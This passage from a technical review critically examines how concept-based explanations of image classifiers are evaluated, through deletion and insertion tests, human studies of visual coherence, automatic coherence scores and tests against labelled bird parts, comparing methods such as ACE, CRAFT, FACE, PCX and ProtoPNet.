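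The theorem proves optimality only for the rebuilt logit, which leaves out the residual, and an estimator based on deletion can be expected to do well in a deletion test. In practice, with a linear head, there is no need to run such a test on the logit, because multiplying scores by weights already gives the answer.

Fel and colleagues also applied eight estimators to four successive blocks of a ResNet50, and on average all three measures improved towards the end of the network. They take this as a reason to extract concepts from the penultimate layer. Some of the improvement is presumably because less of the network follows the later blocks, which makes any estimate easier.

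Contributions differ from image to image, so the same paper also reports how often each concept is the most important one. For the class "lemon", this is the texture of the peel in 90% of the images. In some of the other images, it is a pile of round yellow objects, and the network classifies only 40% of these images correctly. A single importance value for the class would hide this difference.

### Deleting parts of the image

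Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's ranking on 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes they had explained. They segmented each image as before and assigned every segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They looked for the smallest sufficient concepts, which are the fewest that produce the right label on their own, and the smallest destroying concepts, which are the fewest whose removal produces a wrong one. The top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the images the network had classified correctly.

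The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each image was removed. ACE's largest segments each cover about a fifteenth of an image, and one concept can include several, so five concepts may take up most of the object. Painting that much of a photograph grey could make a network misclassify it, whatever the segments showed. As a control, the researchers also removed concepts in random and in reverse order, but this rules out the effect of area only if the important concepts are no larger than the rest.

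Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a further experiment by pasting examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. I find this better evidence that the concepts are sufficient, because the collages contain almost nothing else that could identify the class.

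### Deleting concept scores

CRAFT's deletion test sets a concept's score to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts and measures the change in the class logit, without altering the image. Bhusal and colleagues say they chose Sobol indices for FACE because the CRAFT experiments had shown that these indices identify important concepts better than TCAV does. The tie at 100% in the worked example is one possible reason for the difference.

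For FACE, they measure accuracy instead of the logit. With r concepts,

deletion score = (1/(r + 1)) × Σ (accuracy before any deletion − accuracy after k deletions)

where k runs from 1 to r. This is an area over the curve, so higher is better, the reverse of C-Deletion. The insertion score is the area under the accuracy curve as the concepts return. The table gives the results for a ResNet34 with 25 concepts, averaged over five runs. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, which the researchers reduced to four classes such as "grey hair".

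| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion | CelebA insertion | CelebA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.971 | 0.635 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.577 | – | – |

The highest possible deletion score with 25 concepts is 25/26, or 0.96. FACE's 0.891 on ImageNet is equivalent to accuracy dropping from 100% to zero after about two deletions, CRAFT's score to a drop after about five, and ICE's to a drop after about twelve. But ICE's insertion score is high, so a few of its concepts are enough for the right label, though the network doesn't need them. We would expect this if the network could recognise a husky by either its ears or its fur.

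Insertion is also an easy test for these methods, as label fidelity was, because all the concepts come from images of a single class.

Bhusal and colleagues write that ACE scores substantially lower than the NMF methods on both measures, but ACE's deletion score on ImageNet is slightly higher than ICE's. On CelebA, FACE's lead over CRAFT in the deletion test is smaller than the variation between CRAFT's runs. They suggest that with only four classes, the network may still predict the right one after losing its main concepts.

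Measuring accuracy and measuring logits can also lead to opposite conclusions about a concept. In the worked example, the two concepts contribute 1 and 5 to class A, and 3 and 4 to class B, so the rebuilt logits are 6 and 7 and the label is B. If we delete the first concept, the logits become 5 and 4 and the label changes to A. The first concept raises A's logit but raises B's more, so the network chooses A only when that concept is removed. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply to tests that count labels.

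### What raises a deletion score

Explanations that depend on very few concepts get better deletion scores. Bhusal and colleagues also report a Gini index, which measures how unevenly importance is spread across concepts. With 25 concepts, it reaches its maximum of 0.96 when one concept has all the importance. FACE's index is 0.895 on ImageNet and 0.947 on COCO, so on COCO a single concept must account for almost everything. Bhusal and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a short explanation is easier to read. But an extractor that packed all the evidence for a class into one concept would get the top deletion score even though its explanation would be uninformative, as the "perfect" explanation did under SURF.

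The paper also reports that deletion scores rise sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then level off. Part of this improvement comes from a higher maximum score, which follows the same pattern, rising from 0.83 with 5 concepts to 0.96 with 25 and 0.98 with 50.

It is also unclear how much of FACE's lead comes from its KL penalty. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the KL divergence was 0.302 at every penalty weight tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and it got worse at 0.1. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically zero, so the weight of 10⁻⁵ that the paper recommends for ImageNet seems to have had no effect on the divergence either. But replacing the penalty with a squared error on the logits lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824, which suggests that the KL penalty does have some effect.

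The starting values make a larger difference. For the class "golf", random starting values gave a deletion score of 0.39, and values from a singular value decomposition gave 0.92. This gap is larger than the one between FACE and ICE on ImageNet, so a fair comparison would need the same starting values for every method that uses NMF.

### Networks with built-in concepts

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) apply a removal test to PCMNet, a network that classifies images from its own concepts. PCMNet learns to find parts such as headlights or wings without part labels, and compares each part with typical examples from the training data. The researchers removed the one to five concepts with the largest contributions and recorded the drop. They compared PCMNet with ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, whose concepts are small patches of fixed size, and with the channels of an ordinary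 ResNet50.

| Network | Cars, top 1 removed | Cars, top 5 removed | Birds, top 1 removed | Birds, top 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMNet | 59.3% | 91.7% | 55.1% | 89.9% |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 10.8% | 95.7% | 5.1% | 92.8% |
| PIP-Net (ResNet50) | 9.4% | 93.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 9.3% | 80.1% | 9.4% | 75.5% |
| ResNet50 channels | 1.5% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 5.7% |

The paper describes these figures both as drops in accuracy and as drops in confidence. They can't be percentage points of accuracy, because PIP-Net's drop of 95.7% is larger than its 88.5% accuracy on the cars.

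PCMNet has by far the largest drop when one concept is removed, but the ConvNeXt version of PIP-Net has a larger drop when five are removed. PCMNet's result for one concept depends on how many parts it has. On the car images, removing one concept causes a drop of 80% with four parts and 55% with nine, while removing five causes a drop of about 91% in both cases. When a network calculates its answer from its concepts, the contributions are correct by construction. A large drop after removing one concept then shows that the decision depends mostly on that concept, not that the network's explanation is more faithful.

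The results are more useful as a comparison of estimators. When Alehdaghi and colleagues ranked concepts by activation alone, ignoring the weights, removing PIP-Net's top concept on the cars reduced the output by 0.02% instead of 10.8%. For PCMNet, the drop shrank from 59.3% to 37.9%. We would expect this from the theorem, since the final layer is linear.

A second test covered 10, 20 or 30% of the image around the most active concept. PCMNet's accuracy fell more gradually than that of competing models, which the paper attributes to overlap between PCMNet's broad parts. A small drop counts in PCMNet's favour here, although a large drop did in the first test. The two results are compatible if the rectangle leaves enough of a part visible for its concept to stay active, but then covering the region did not delete the concept.

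### Prototypes from relevance or from activations

Dreyer and colleagues use relevance to choose prototypes in their method, PCX. It treats each channel as a concept and computes the channel's relevance to the prediction for every training image of a class. Each image is then represented by a list of relevance values, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. PCX fits a Gaussian mixture model to these lists, describing them with a few Gaussian distributions that can overlap, each with its own centre and spread. For each distribution, the prototype is the training image whose list is closest to the centre.

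Such a prototype describes an overall way of recognising the class. One flamingo prototype, for example, represents birds standing in water. The user can subtract the centre from a new image's list to see which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In one flamingo photograph, water had unusually high relevance and the colour red had unusually low relevance.

The same procedure works with activations in place of relevance values, so the two can be compared directly. Dreyer and colleagues did this on 20 ImageNet classes with five measures:

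- For faithfulness, they set the channels that matter most to the nearest prototype to zero, one after another, and measured the change in the logit.
- For stability, they found five prototypes on different subsets of the data, matched them up and calculated their cosine similarity.
- Sparseness is higher the less a prototype's list resembles one with equal values throughout.
- For coverage, they took eight related classes, such as kinds of cat, and counted how often the nearest prototype belonged to the right one. Guessing would give 12.5%.
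- For outlier detection, they tested how well the model separates those eight classes from five others in the same family. Guessing would give 50%.

The table shows the results for a ResNet18, averaged over its layers. Guided backpropagation is a version of activation times slope that discards negative slopes during the backward pass.

| Basis of the prototypes | Faithfulness | Stability | Sparseness | Coverage | Outlier detection |
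|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 14.2 | 90.6 | 36.6 | 66.5 | 78.8 |
| Activation times slope | 14.2 | 90.7 | 36.6 | 66.3 | 78.3 |
| Relevance propagation, composite rule | 13.6 | 99.0 | 22.8 | 56.5 | 73.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 13.0 | 99.3 | 30.9 | 59.3 | 74.8 |
| Mean activation | 13.1 | 98.8 | 12.2 | 41.6 | 60.8 |
| Largest activation | 12.5 | 99.2 | 4.9 | 39.5 | 57.7 |

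Relevance propagation with the ε-rule scores better than both mean and maximum activation on every measure except stability. Its faithfulness score is only about 8% higher than that of mean activation, but the difference is well outside the standard error of about 0.1. On a VGG-16 the difference is smaller, with scores of 12.2 for relevance propagation and 11.9 for maximum activation. Guided backpropagation does no better than mean activation on the ResNet18, so the benefit of using relevance depends on how it is calculated.

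The high stability of the activation prototypes is less impressive than it looks because their lists are close to uniform. Two nearly uniform lists are similar whatever images they come from, and a method that always returned the same value for every channel would score 100 for stability.

Coverage is biased in the other direction. Each relevance value is computed for the logit of a particular class, presumably the predicted one, so that class's weights affect the whole list. A list of relevances is therefore easier to match to the right class than a list of activations, because it already partly encodes the network's prediction.

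Using more prototypes per class improved coverage, sparseness and outlier detection but reduced stability. Faithfulness hardly changed, except that it improved when the researchers deleted only the top 10% of the channels. The mixture model also performed better than k-means, with coverage of 66.5 against 62.8 on ResNet18.

The prototypes also exposed faults in the training data. For the class "carton", the most relevant concept was a Chinese watermark printed across the pictures, and a group of unusual images showed cats sitting in cartons. PCX can also flag unfamiliar images. It did this better than three dedicated methods with networks trained on birds, but one of those methods did slightly better on ImageNet.

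### Whether deletion removes the concept

Kumar and Ahuja reject all of these deletion tests for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to remove all of a concept and nothing else. ACE paints its segments grey, MCD fills them in with an inpainting model, HU-MCD masks them, and CRAFT sets concept scores to zero. CDISCO has two tests, one that paints pixels and one that sets network weights to zero. Research on heat maps has found that the usual replacement values don't guarantee a clean removal.

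In the worked example, the effect of removing the second concept depends on how it is removed. Setting its score to zero leaves a logit of 1. Removing everything in the direction of P2 lowers the logit further, to 0.5, because P1 and P2 both use channel 2 and so some of the first concept's activity also lies along P2. If the score were instead replaced with its average over the class, and that average were 0.8, the logit would fall only to 5. Each method suits a different question, and the last is a reasonable choice for asking why this photograph scores higher than a typical member of its class.

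Their second objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything the network has processed. Removing everything along P2 changes the rebuilt channel averages from (2, 2, 3) to (2, 0.9, −0.3), but an average cannot be negative after ReLU. A non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so a drop in the score may have little to do with the concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on features it should not have used.

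The strength of this objection depends on where the deletion takes place. With a linear head, deleting a concept at the last layer lowers the logit by exactly the concept's contribution, however unnatural the activations are, so the objection has little force against CRAFT's test at that layer. The test is also least needed there, because the contributions are already known. The objection is much more serious for tests that delete pixels or use earlier layers, where no such formula gives the contributions.

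Inpainting keeps the image realistic by filling the gap with plausible content, but the inpainting model may paint in another ear where the test has just removed one. Averaging the classifier's output over many plausible replacements would be more accurate, as Kumar and Ahuja agree, but it requires a good model of what images look like and a lot of computation. HU-MCD's masking needs no replacement content, and Kumar and Ahuja accept that it helps the classifier ignore the hidden area.

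Insertion tests start from a blank input, so the tester doesn't have to remove a concept from a complete image. However, a blank input is even further from a normal one, and the first few steps largely determine the score. It is still worth using both removal and insertion tests, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other, as ICE did.

Kumar and Ahuja's solution, SURF, deletes nothing, but it can't replace a test of one concept at a time. Measuring how unnatural the altered activations are would address their second objection more directly. Fel and colleagues do this for reconstructions, using the distance to the nearest real activations. On a ResNet50, the distance was 0.29 for NMF and k-means and 0.36 for PCA. Testers could calculate this distance after every deletion and give less weight to any drop that occurs far from real data.

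## Visual coherence: studies with people and automatic scores

Deleting a concept can show that the network relies on it, but a user still has to work out what the concept is from a few pictures, called prototypes. If these are of an ear, a paw, a collar and a patch of snow, knowing the concept's contribution to the logit explains very little.

Researchers check visual coherence by asking people to find the image that doesn't belong, name a concept, match a highlighted region to one of several concepts, or rate how clear a concept is. Ratings are the easiest to collect, but they have no right answer, so they can't show whether a participant who finds a concept clear has understood it correctly.

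### Intruders and names

Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 people sets of six images and asked which one was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones correctly.

With scores this high, no other method could do noticeably better. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, suspect that the task is too easy. They suggest using patches that fit the concept less well, or an intruder that slightly resembles it. Weaker examples would also fill a gap in the ACE study, where participants never had to judge doubtful segments because ACE discards those far from a cluster's centre.

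In another questionnaire, 30 people saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

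In one example of this disagreement, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" for a set of segments, and 8 wrote "face" or "head" for the same set. Both groups had noticed people in the pictures, but a user who wants to know whether the classifier depends on faces would get two different answers.

### Matching a region to a concept

Zhang and colleagues set a harder task. Each participant saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five prototypes. They had to pick the concept that the region belonged to, and random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. They also described each concept in one or two words. Participants practiced on five images before the 15 test images.

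The 157 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Zhang and colleagues divided them into nine groups of about 17 people, one for each combination of three extraction methods and three classifiers. The table shows the share of correct matches, with the participants' average confidence in brackets.

| Classifier | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
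| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% (78%) | 66.3% (76%) | 37.8% (78%) |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% (69%) | 44.8% (75%) | 40.0% (76%) |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% (80%) | 78.6% (75%) | 57.0% (61%) |

NMF clearly beat PCA on all three classifiers. Its lead over clustering was statistically significant only on Inception-V3, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as easy to interpret as those from clustering. The clustering method, k-means on the feature map, stands in for ACE but uses no image segments.

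PCA's results are closer to guessing than they look, because Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%. Someone who guesses on all 15 questions has a 40% chance of being excluded, and the remaining guessers would average about 27%.

Participants' confidence poorly reflected their understanding. With Inception-V3, people in the PCA group were 76% confident and matched 40% of the regions correctly, while those in the NMF group were 69% confident and matched 63%. The PCA group seemed to notice its difficulty only on the birds. Nauta and Seifert warn more generally that what people report about explanations often differs from how well they use them.

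To compare the descriptions, Zhang and colleagues converted the words into GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the cosine similarity between participants. NMF scored between 0.57 and 0.70 and PCA between 0.49 and 0.59, but the difference was significant only for the birds.

### The best fidelity and the least understanding

PCA had the best fidelity in the same paper's reconstruction tests, but people understood its concepts worst on every classifier. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a sketch of image patches that contain mouths and eyes. To put numbers on the sketch, suppose four patches have the values (4, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 4), where the first number is the amount of mouth and the second the amount of eyes.

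After PCA subtracts the mean, (2, 2), the points lie on a single line in the direction (1, −1), so one PCA concept rebuilds all four patches perfectly. NMF needs two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but people would recognise them as "mouth" and "eyes". The PCA concept means "more mouth and less eye than average", which is efficient but hard to put into words. K-means would need four clusters to be as accurate, and some of them would point in nearly the same direction.

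This can't be the whole explanation, because the prototypes and test photographs in the matching task all scored high on their concepts. In this example, participants would have seen only mouths and matched them easily. PCA's later directions are probably a bigger problem. Each has to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, so it tends to mix several patterns. With three patterns, a direction such as (1, 1, −1) gives a high score to any patch with a lot of the first pattern or a lot of the second, and its prototypes could show either.

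The results don't imply that higher fidelity always makes concepts harder to understand. NMF came close to PCA on fidelity, and clustering had the worst fidelity without being the easiest to understand. The number of concepts may be a more serious obstacle. Participants saw the five highest-weighted concepts of the ten that each extractor found, but the surrogate needed 30 or more to come close to the network's accuracy. Because NMF's concepts change whenever their number does, the concepts that people understood are not the ones that gave the best fidelity. Thirty concepts for a single class would presumably also be harder to tell apart.

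### Concepts built from segments

Grobrügge and colleagues used a similar matching task to compare HU-MCD, which takes its image regions from the Segment Anything Model, with ACE and the original MCD. They recruited 41 people online, and each answered five questions per method. Each concept had ten prototypes, and the researchers drew the five candidates at random from the ten most influential concepts of the class.

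| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD did much better than the other methods in matching, with 144 correct matches against 88 for ACE and 64 for MCD, out of 205 answers per method. Grobrügge and colleagues give the chance level as 20%, but this assumes that people pick one candidate. Participants could pick up to three, or none, and someone who picked three at random would include the right one 60% of the time.

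MCD's results show why recognising a concept isn't enough. Participants marked half of its concepts as recognisable but could match fewer than a third of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's concepts for a class looked very similar, so people could recognise each one but couldn't tell them apart. People's descriptions of two different MCD concepts were also nearly as similar (0.38) as their descriptions of a single one (0.41). Zhang and colleagues make no such comparison between concepts, so the similarities they report are hard to interpret.

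Grobrügge and colleagues attribute HU-MCD's success to the segmentation model, which learned from human-annotated masks. This is plausible, but it means that the regions make sense to people before the classifier processes them. A useful control would be to cluster the same segments using features from an unrelated network. If people matched those concepts just as well, the 70% would mostly reflect the segmentation model.

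The study also does not show whether HU-MCD is easier to understand than NMF, because it did not include ICE or CRAFT, which use NMF. In Kumar and Ahuja's tests, MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD as the number of concepts grew, so HU-MCD's clearer regions may come with some loss of fidelity.

### Rating concepts and generated images

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent a concept was. They drew 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late layer of a FaCT network, and 30 single channels from each of the two layers of a comparable network without concept extraction. Each question showed the ten images that activated the concept or channel most. Questions about FaCT's concepts had one version with the relevant pixels highlighted and one without, and no volunteer saw both.

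Participants rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels in both layers. Highlighting also raised the scores, by about half a point on average for the early-layer concepts. Early layers respond to simple patterns, which are hard to spot in a whole photograph. One concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points.

The evidence for the highlighting is weaker than the evidence for the concepts. The 460 questions were split among ten groups, so only about four people rated each picture. The chart comparing scores with and without highlighting covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without it. Some of these presumably scored low because they had strict raters by chance, and their scores would tend to rise with new raters even if the highlighting made no difference. A fairer comparison would include all 200 concepts.

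In an online questionnaire, Borycki and colleagues asked participants to rate prototypes, the artificial images that ProDG generates for each rotated channel. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much a prototype resembled the input photograph, whether they could find the prototype's features in it, and how well a row of prototypes belonged together. The third rating directly measures visual coherence, but the paper gives no average for any of the three.

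It does give results for a choice between two sets of prototypes. ProDG started from the names of the classes that activated the channels most for one set, and from random class names for the other. On ImageNet, participants picked the right set for the photograph 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, but its p-value of 0.00003 would correspond to about 80 answers, or fewer than 30 people if everyone answered all three ImageNet questions.

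This result does not establish that the prototypes show what the channels detect. If ProDG starts from the word "husky", people can probably match the generated image to a photograph of a husky regardless of what the channel responds to. The paper also lists 57% for EPIC and 59% for another prototype method, InfoDisent. Neither generates images from class names, so these figures must come from a different task.

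In another task, participants chose which of the three methods best explained the network's decision. An average rank of 2 would mean no preference. ProDG averaged 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. Borycki and colleagues report significant differences between ProDG and InfoDisent and between InfoDisent and EPIC, but not between ProDG and EPIC. This can't be right, because the gap between ProDG and EPIC is the largest and the test uses the same threshold for all three pairs.

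Some earlier evidence favours real photographs. Nauta and Seifert report that Borowski and colleagues found natural images helped both experts and lay people predict a network's activations better than synthetic ones did. Image generators have become far more realistic since then, so ProDG's images might do better, but the questionnaire didn't test this.

### Prototypes built into the network

Explanations from networks such as ProtoPNet make sense only if each prototype shows something meaningful and looks like the region the network matches to it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, tested both requirements on six such networks, with ACE for comparison. They used photographs of birds, cars, and members of the cat and dog families. The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers who had answered all seven qualifying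 questions correctly.

Annotators saw two prototypes from different methods and marked one, both or neither as good. They judged similarity the same way, using two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region the network had matched to it. ACE doesn't classify images, so each of its pairs was two patches from the same concept. In a third test, people guessed the network's decision from its ten most active prototypes.

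| Method | Prototype judged good | Prototype and region judged similar | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

These networks are supposed to reason that "this looks like that", but people usually disagreed with the matches. The similarity scores are all below 50%, which is how often an annotator picking at random among "first", "second", "both" and "neither" would approve each item, so people were actively rejecting the matches. Even TesNet, whose prototypes almost everyone accepted, matched them to regions that annotators found similar only 43% of the time.

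One likely reason is that the network measures similarity differently from people. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues compressed images or added faint noise to them. ProtoPNet's similarity scores for its prototypes then dropped drastically, although the images looked the same to people.

The gap between ACE's 30.6% and its 99% in the intruder test probably has more to do with the tasks than with the different datasets and networks. To find an intruder, people only need to see that five images have more in common with each other than with the sixth. Davoodi and colleagues asked whether two patches showed the same thing. Two different parts of a dog can fail that test, even though people could still pick out a patch of sky as the intruder among dog parts.

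The instructions for judging prototypes also affect what a high score means. Annotators had to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying, for example, that the picture shows a bird because of that part. They would reject a patch of snow as a prototype for "husky", even if the network relied on snow and the prototype accurately showed this. The test therefore penalises prototypes that reveal a network's mistakes. It also showed annotators only one patch at a time, so it can't measure whether several examples of a prototype show the same concept.

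The way a prototype is displayed can also affect how people judge it. ProtoPNet marks a prototype with a rectangle, which may include part of the bird even if the network responded only to the background. Davoodi and colleagues replaced the rectangles with outlines around the areas where activation exceeded 70%. With the rectangles, annotators might have approved a prototype because of something the network had not responded to.

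The scores for guessing decisions look much better, except for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can belong to several classes. But each prototype came with a class number and a confidence value, so participants could add up the numbers without studying the pictures. In HIVE, an earlier study that hid the activation values, people predicted only 43 to 48% of the correct decisions, according to Nauta and Seifert. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every decision that changed when the network used only its top ten prototypes. This removed 88% of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird images, so its score of 48.8% comes from the easiest cases.

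### Automatic scores

Studies with people are slow, and a network can have thousands of concepts. The simplest automatic substitute uses images in which people have already labelled the parts of each object. For PIP-Net, researchers took the ten patches most similar to each prototype and checked whether they showed the same labelled part of a bird. Nauta and Seifert report a purity of up to 93% on this measure. Its main limitation, they note, is that a prototype for a colour or texture may be clear to people without corresponding to any labelled part.

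*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) extends this approach to 22 automatic measures of prototype networks, 13 of them new. The measures cover several properties besides visual coherence, including how compact an explanation is. PIP-Net scored as more interpretable than ProtoPNet and ProtoPool.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' C²-score uses a separate vision model, DINOv2, instead of labels to measure how closely the regions that activate a concept resemble each other. In their experience, the available annotations left out concepts such as helmets and grass, or divided objects differently from the network.

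DINOv2 turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, and another network enlarges this grid to one vector per pixel. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues subtract the average vector over the dataset, because otherwise even unrelated pixels look somewhat similar. For every image I, they then average the vectors, giving more weight to the pixels that contributed more to the concept:

E(I) = Σ (share of the concept's activation due to the pixel) × (DINOv2 vector of the pixel)

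The next step compares these averages between images:

consistency = Σ S(I) × S(J) × cos(E(I), E(J))

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different images, and S(I) is image I's share of the concept's total activation. Suppose three images have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the cosine similarity is 0.8 between the first and second, 0.6 between the first and third, and 0.4 between the second and third, the consistency is

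2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.41

Finally, they average the consistency over all concepts and subtract the consistency of a "random" concept, which highlights arbitrary regions. The subtraction is meant to make methods comparable, because images of a single class resemble each other whatever a method highlights. The random concept's consistency was 0.0005 on images of all classes and 0.40 on images of one class.

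Subtraction alone doesn't put the methods on the same scale. A perfect concept that all classes share can score close to 1, but a perfect concept for one class can score at most about 0.6. This puts CRAFT, whose concepts are specific to one class, at a disadvantage against FaCT on the C²-score. The formula also leaves out each image's comparison with itself without adjusting for it, which limits consistency to 0.62 in the example with three images and to 0.9 with ten equally active images. Dividing each method's score by the highest it could reach would be fairer. FaCT's lead over single channels (0.37 against 0.09 in one comparison) is more convincing than its lead over CRAFT, since neither FaCT nor single channels are limited to one class.

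Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the score against the late-layer ratings from their own study. For each of the 38 volunteers, they calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and the concepts' consistency scores, where 1 would mean the same order. All 38 correlations were positive, with 33 above 0.4 and 20 above 0.7. This is good agreement for a score computed without human ratings. But each person rated only a small sample, and the researchers say that a study designed for this purpose would be more informative. Similarity as measured by DINOv2 may also differ from what people see, so a concept that people find clear could still get a low score.

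In *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts with Objects and Language*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2022) present SOLaCE, a framework that uses objects and language to assign words to automatically extracted concepts and assess how meaningful they are. In a user study, the automatic evaluations agreed closely with people's judgements of visual coherence. Leemann and colleagues also published 2,600 human ratings of visual concepts, which others could use to test a measure such as the C²-score on concepts from outside its own study.

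Other measures compare whole images. Borycki and colleagues use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes two images through a trained network and measures how far apart their internal representations are. A low value means that the images look alike. They want a high value, to show that ProDG doesn't generate the same picture every time, although a good concept might be expected to have a low average. They report averages of 0.61 to 0.64.

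Both readings make sense, because useful prototypes should share the relevant pattern and differ in everything else. LPIPS on whole images cannot separate the two, because it would be high both for five photographs of striped fur on different animals and for five unrelated photographs. Comparing only the highlighted regions would measure visual coherence more closely. Borycki and colleagues do not test whether their LPIPS values agree with people's ratings.

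### Clear concepts that the network does not use

Asphalt is common enough in photographs of police vans to pass ACE's filter, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that it was not important for the prediction, while the word "Police" on the side of the van was. A person could therefore recognise the asphalt concept easily without learning why the network chose "police van".

This can happen because most extraction methods don't use the network's output. A network with 1,000 classes uses the same feature map for all of them, so the map may represent asphalt because some other class depends on it. In the worked example, the concept vector P1 is (2, 1, 0), which always contributes zero to the logit of a class with weights (1, −2, 1), because 2 − 2 = 0. Every prototype of P1 could show asphalt, and every participant could match them correctly, but deleting P1 would leave that logit unchanged.

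HU-MCD calculates how strongly a concept is present separately from how much it contributes to the logit. For the class "tailed frog", one concept shows human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the photographs. The prototypes are easy to understand, but users need the contribution to find out whether the classifier has learned to use hands to identify the class. Grobrügge and colleagues recommend calculating it for this purpose.

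A concept can also matter to the network without making visual sense. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a classifier that has to detect "sun or dog" and uses one prototype for both. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a real case in FaCT's early layers, where a few concepts were active on every image and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers think these concepts represent the average activation, which the network needs to rebuild any image's features, so there is probably no particular pattern for a user to recognise.

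The published averages from the matching studies can't show how often visual coherence and relevance go together, because Zhang and colleagues showed participants only the five concepts with the highest weights, and Grobrügge and colleagues chose from the ten most influential. A study that also included unimportant concepts could compare each concept's contribution to the logit with how often people match it correctly.

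## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows which concepts an ordinary trained network uses, so nobody can check directly whether an explanation of it is right. Fidelity, relevance and visual coherence are substitutes for that check, but it is hard to tell how high a good score should be without a case where the answer is known. Researchers have therefore compared concepts with features that people labelled in photographs, trained networks to depend on a feature the researchers had added, and tested random concepts and untrained networks, where there is nothing meaningful to find.

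### Labelled bird parts

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tests a post-hoc concept bottleneck. This method turns an existing network's features into scores for named concepts, then trains a new final layer to classify from those scores. The test uses a ResNet-18 and about 11,800 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Annotators had labelled each photograph for 112 concepts, such as "white throat", and marked the centres of 12 body parts. The concept vectors come from linear classifiers, as in TCAV, and a concept's contribution is again its score times its weight.

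They propose three metrics:

- Global importance is the cosine similarity between the weights and the annotators' record of which concepts each kind of bird has. It ranges from −1 to 1.
- Existence is the share of the concepts with the largest contributions that annotators had marked as present in the photograph.
- Location is the share of those concepts whose heat map covers the right body part. The test keeps the most active part of the map, such as the top twelfth of the image, and checks whether it contains the part's centre. For "hooked seabird beak", this is the centre of the beak. It covers the 89 concepts that belong to a body part.

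The table gives the results for the single most important concept. The chance level for location is the share of the image that the test keeps.

| Test | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Concept exists, all test images | 49.3% | – |
| Concept exists, correctly classified images | 55.4% | – |
| Centre in the most active twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Centre in the most active quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| Centre in the most active half | 59.0% | 50% |

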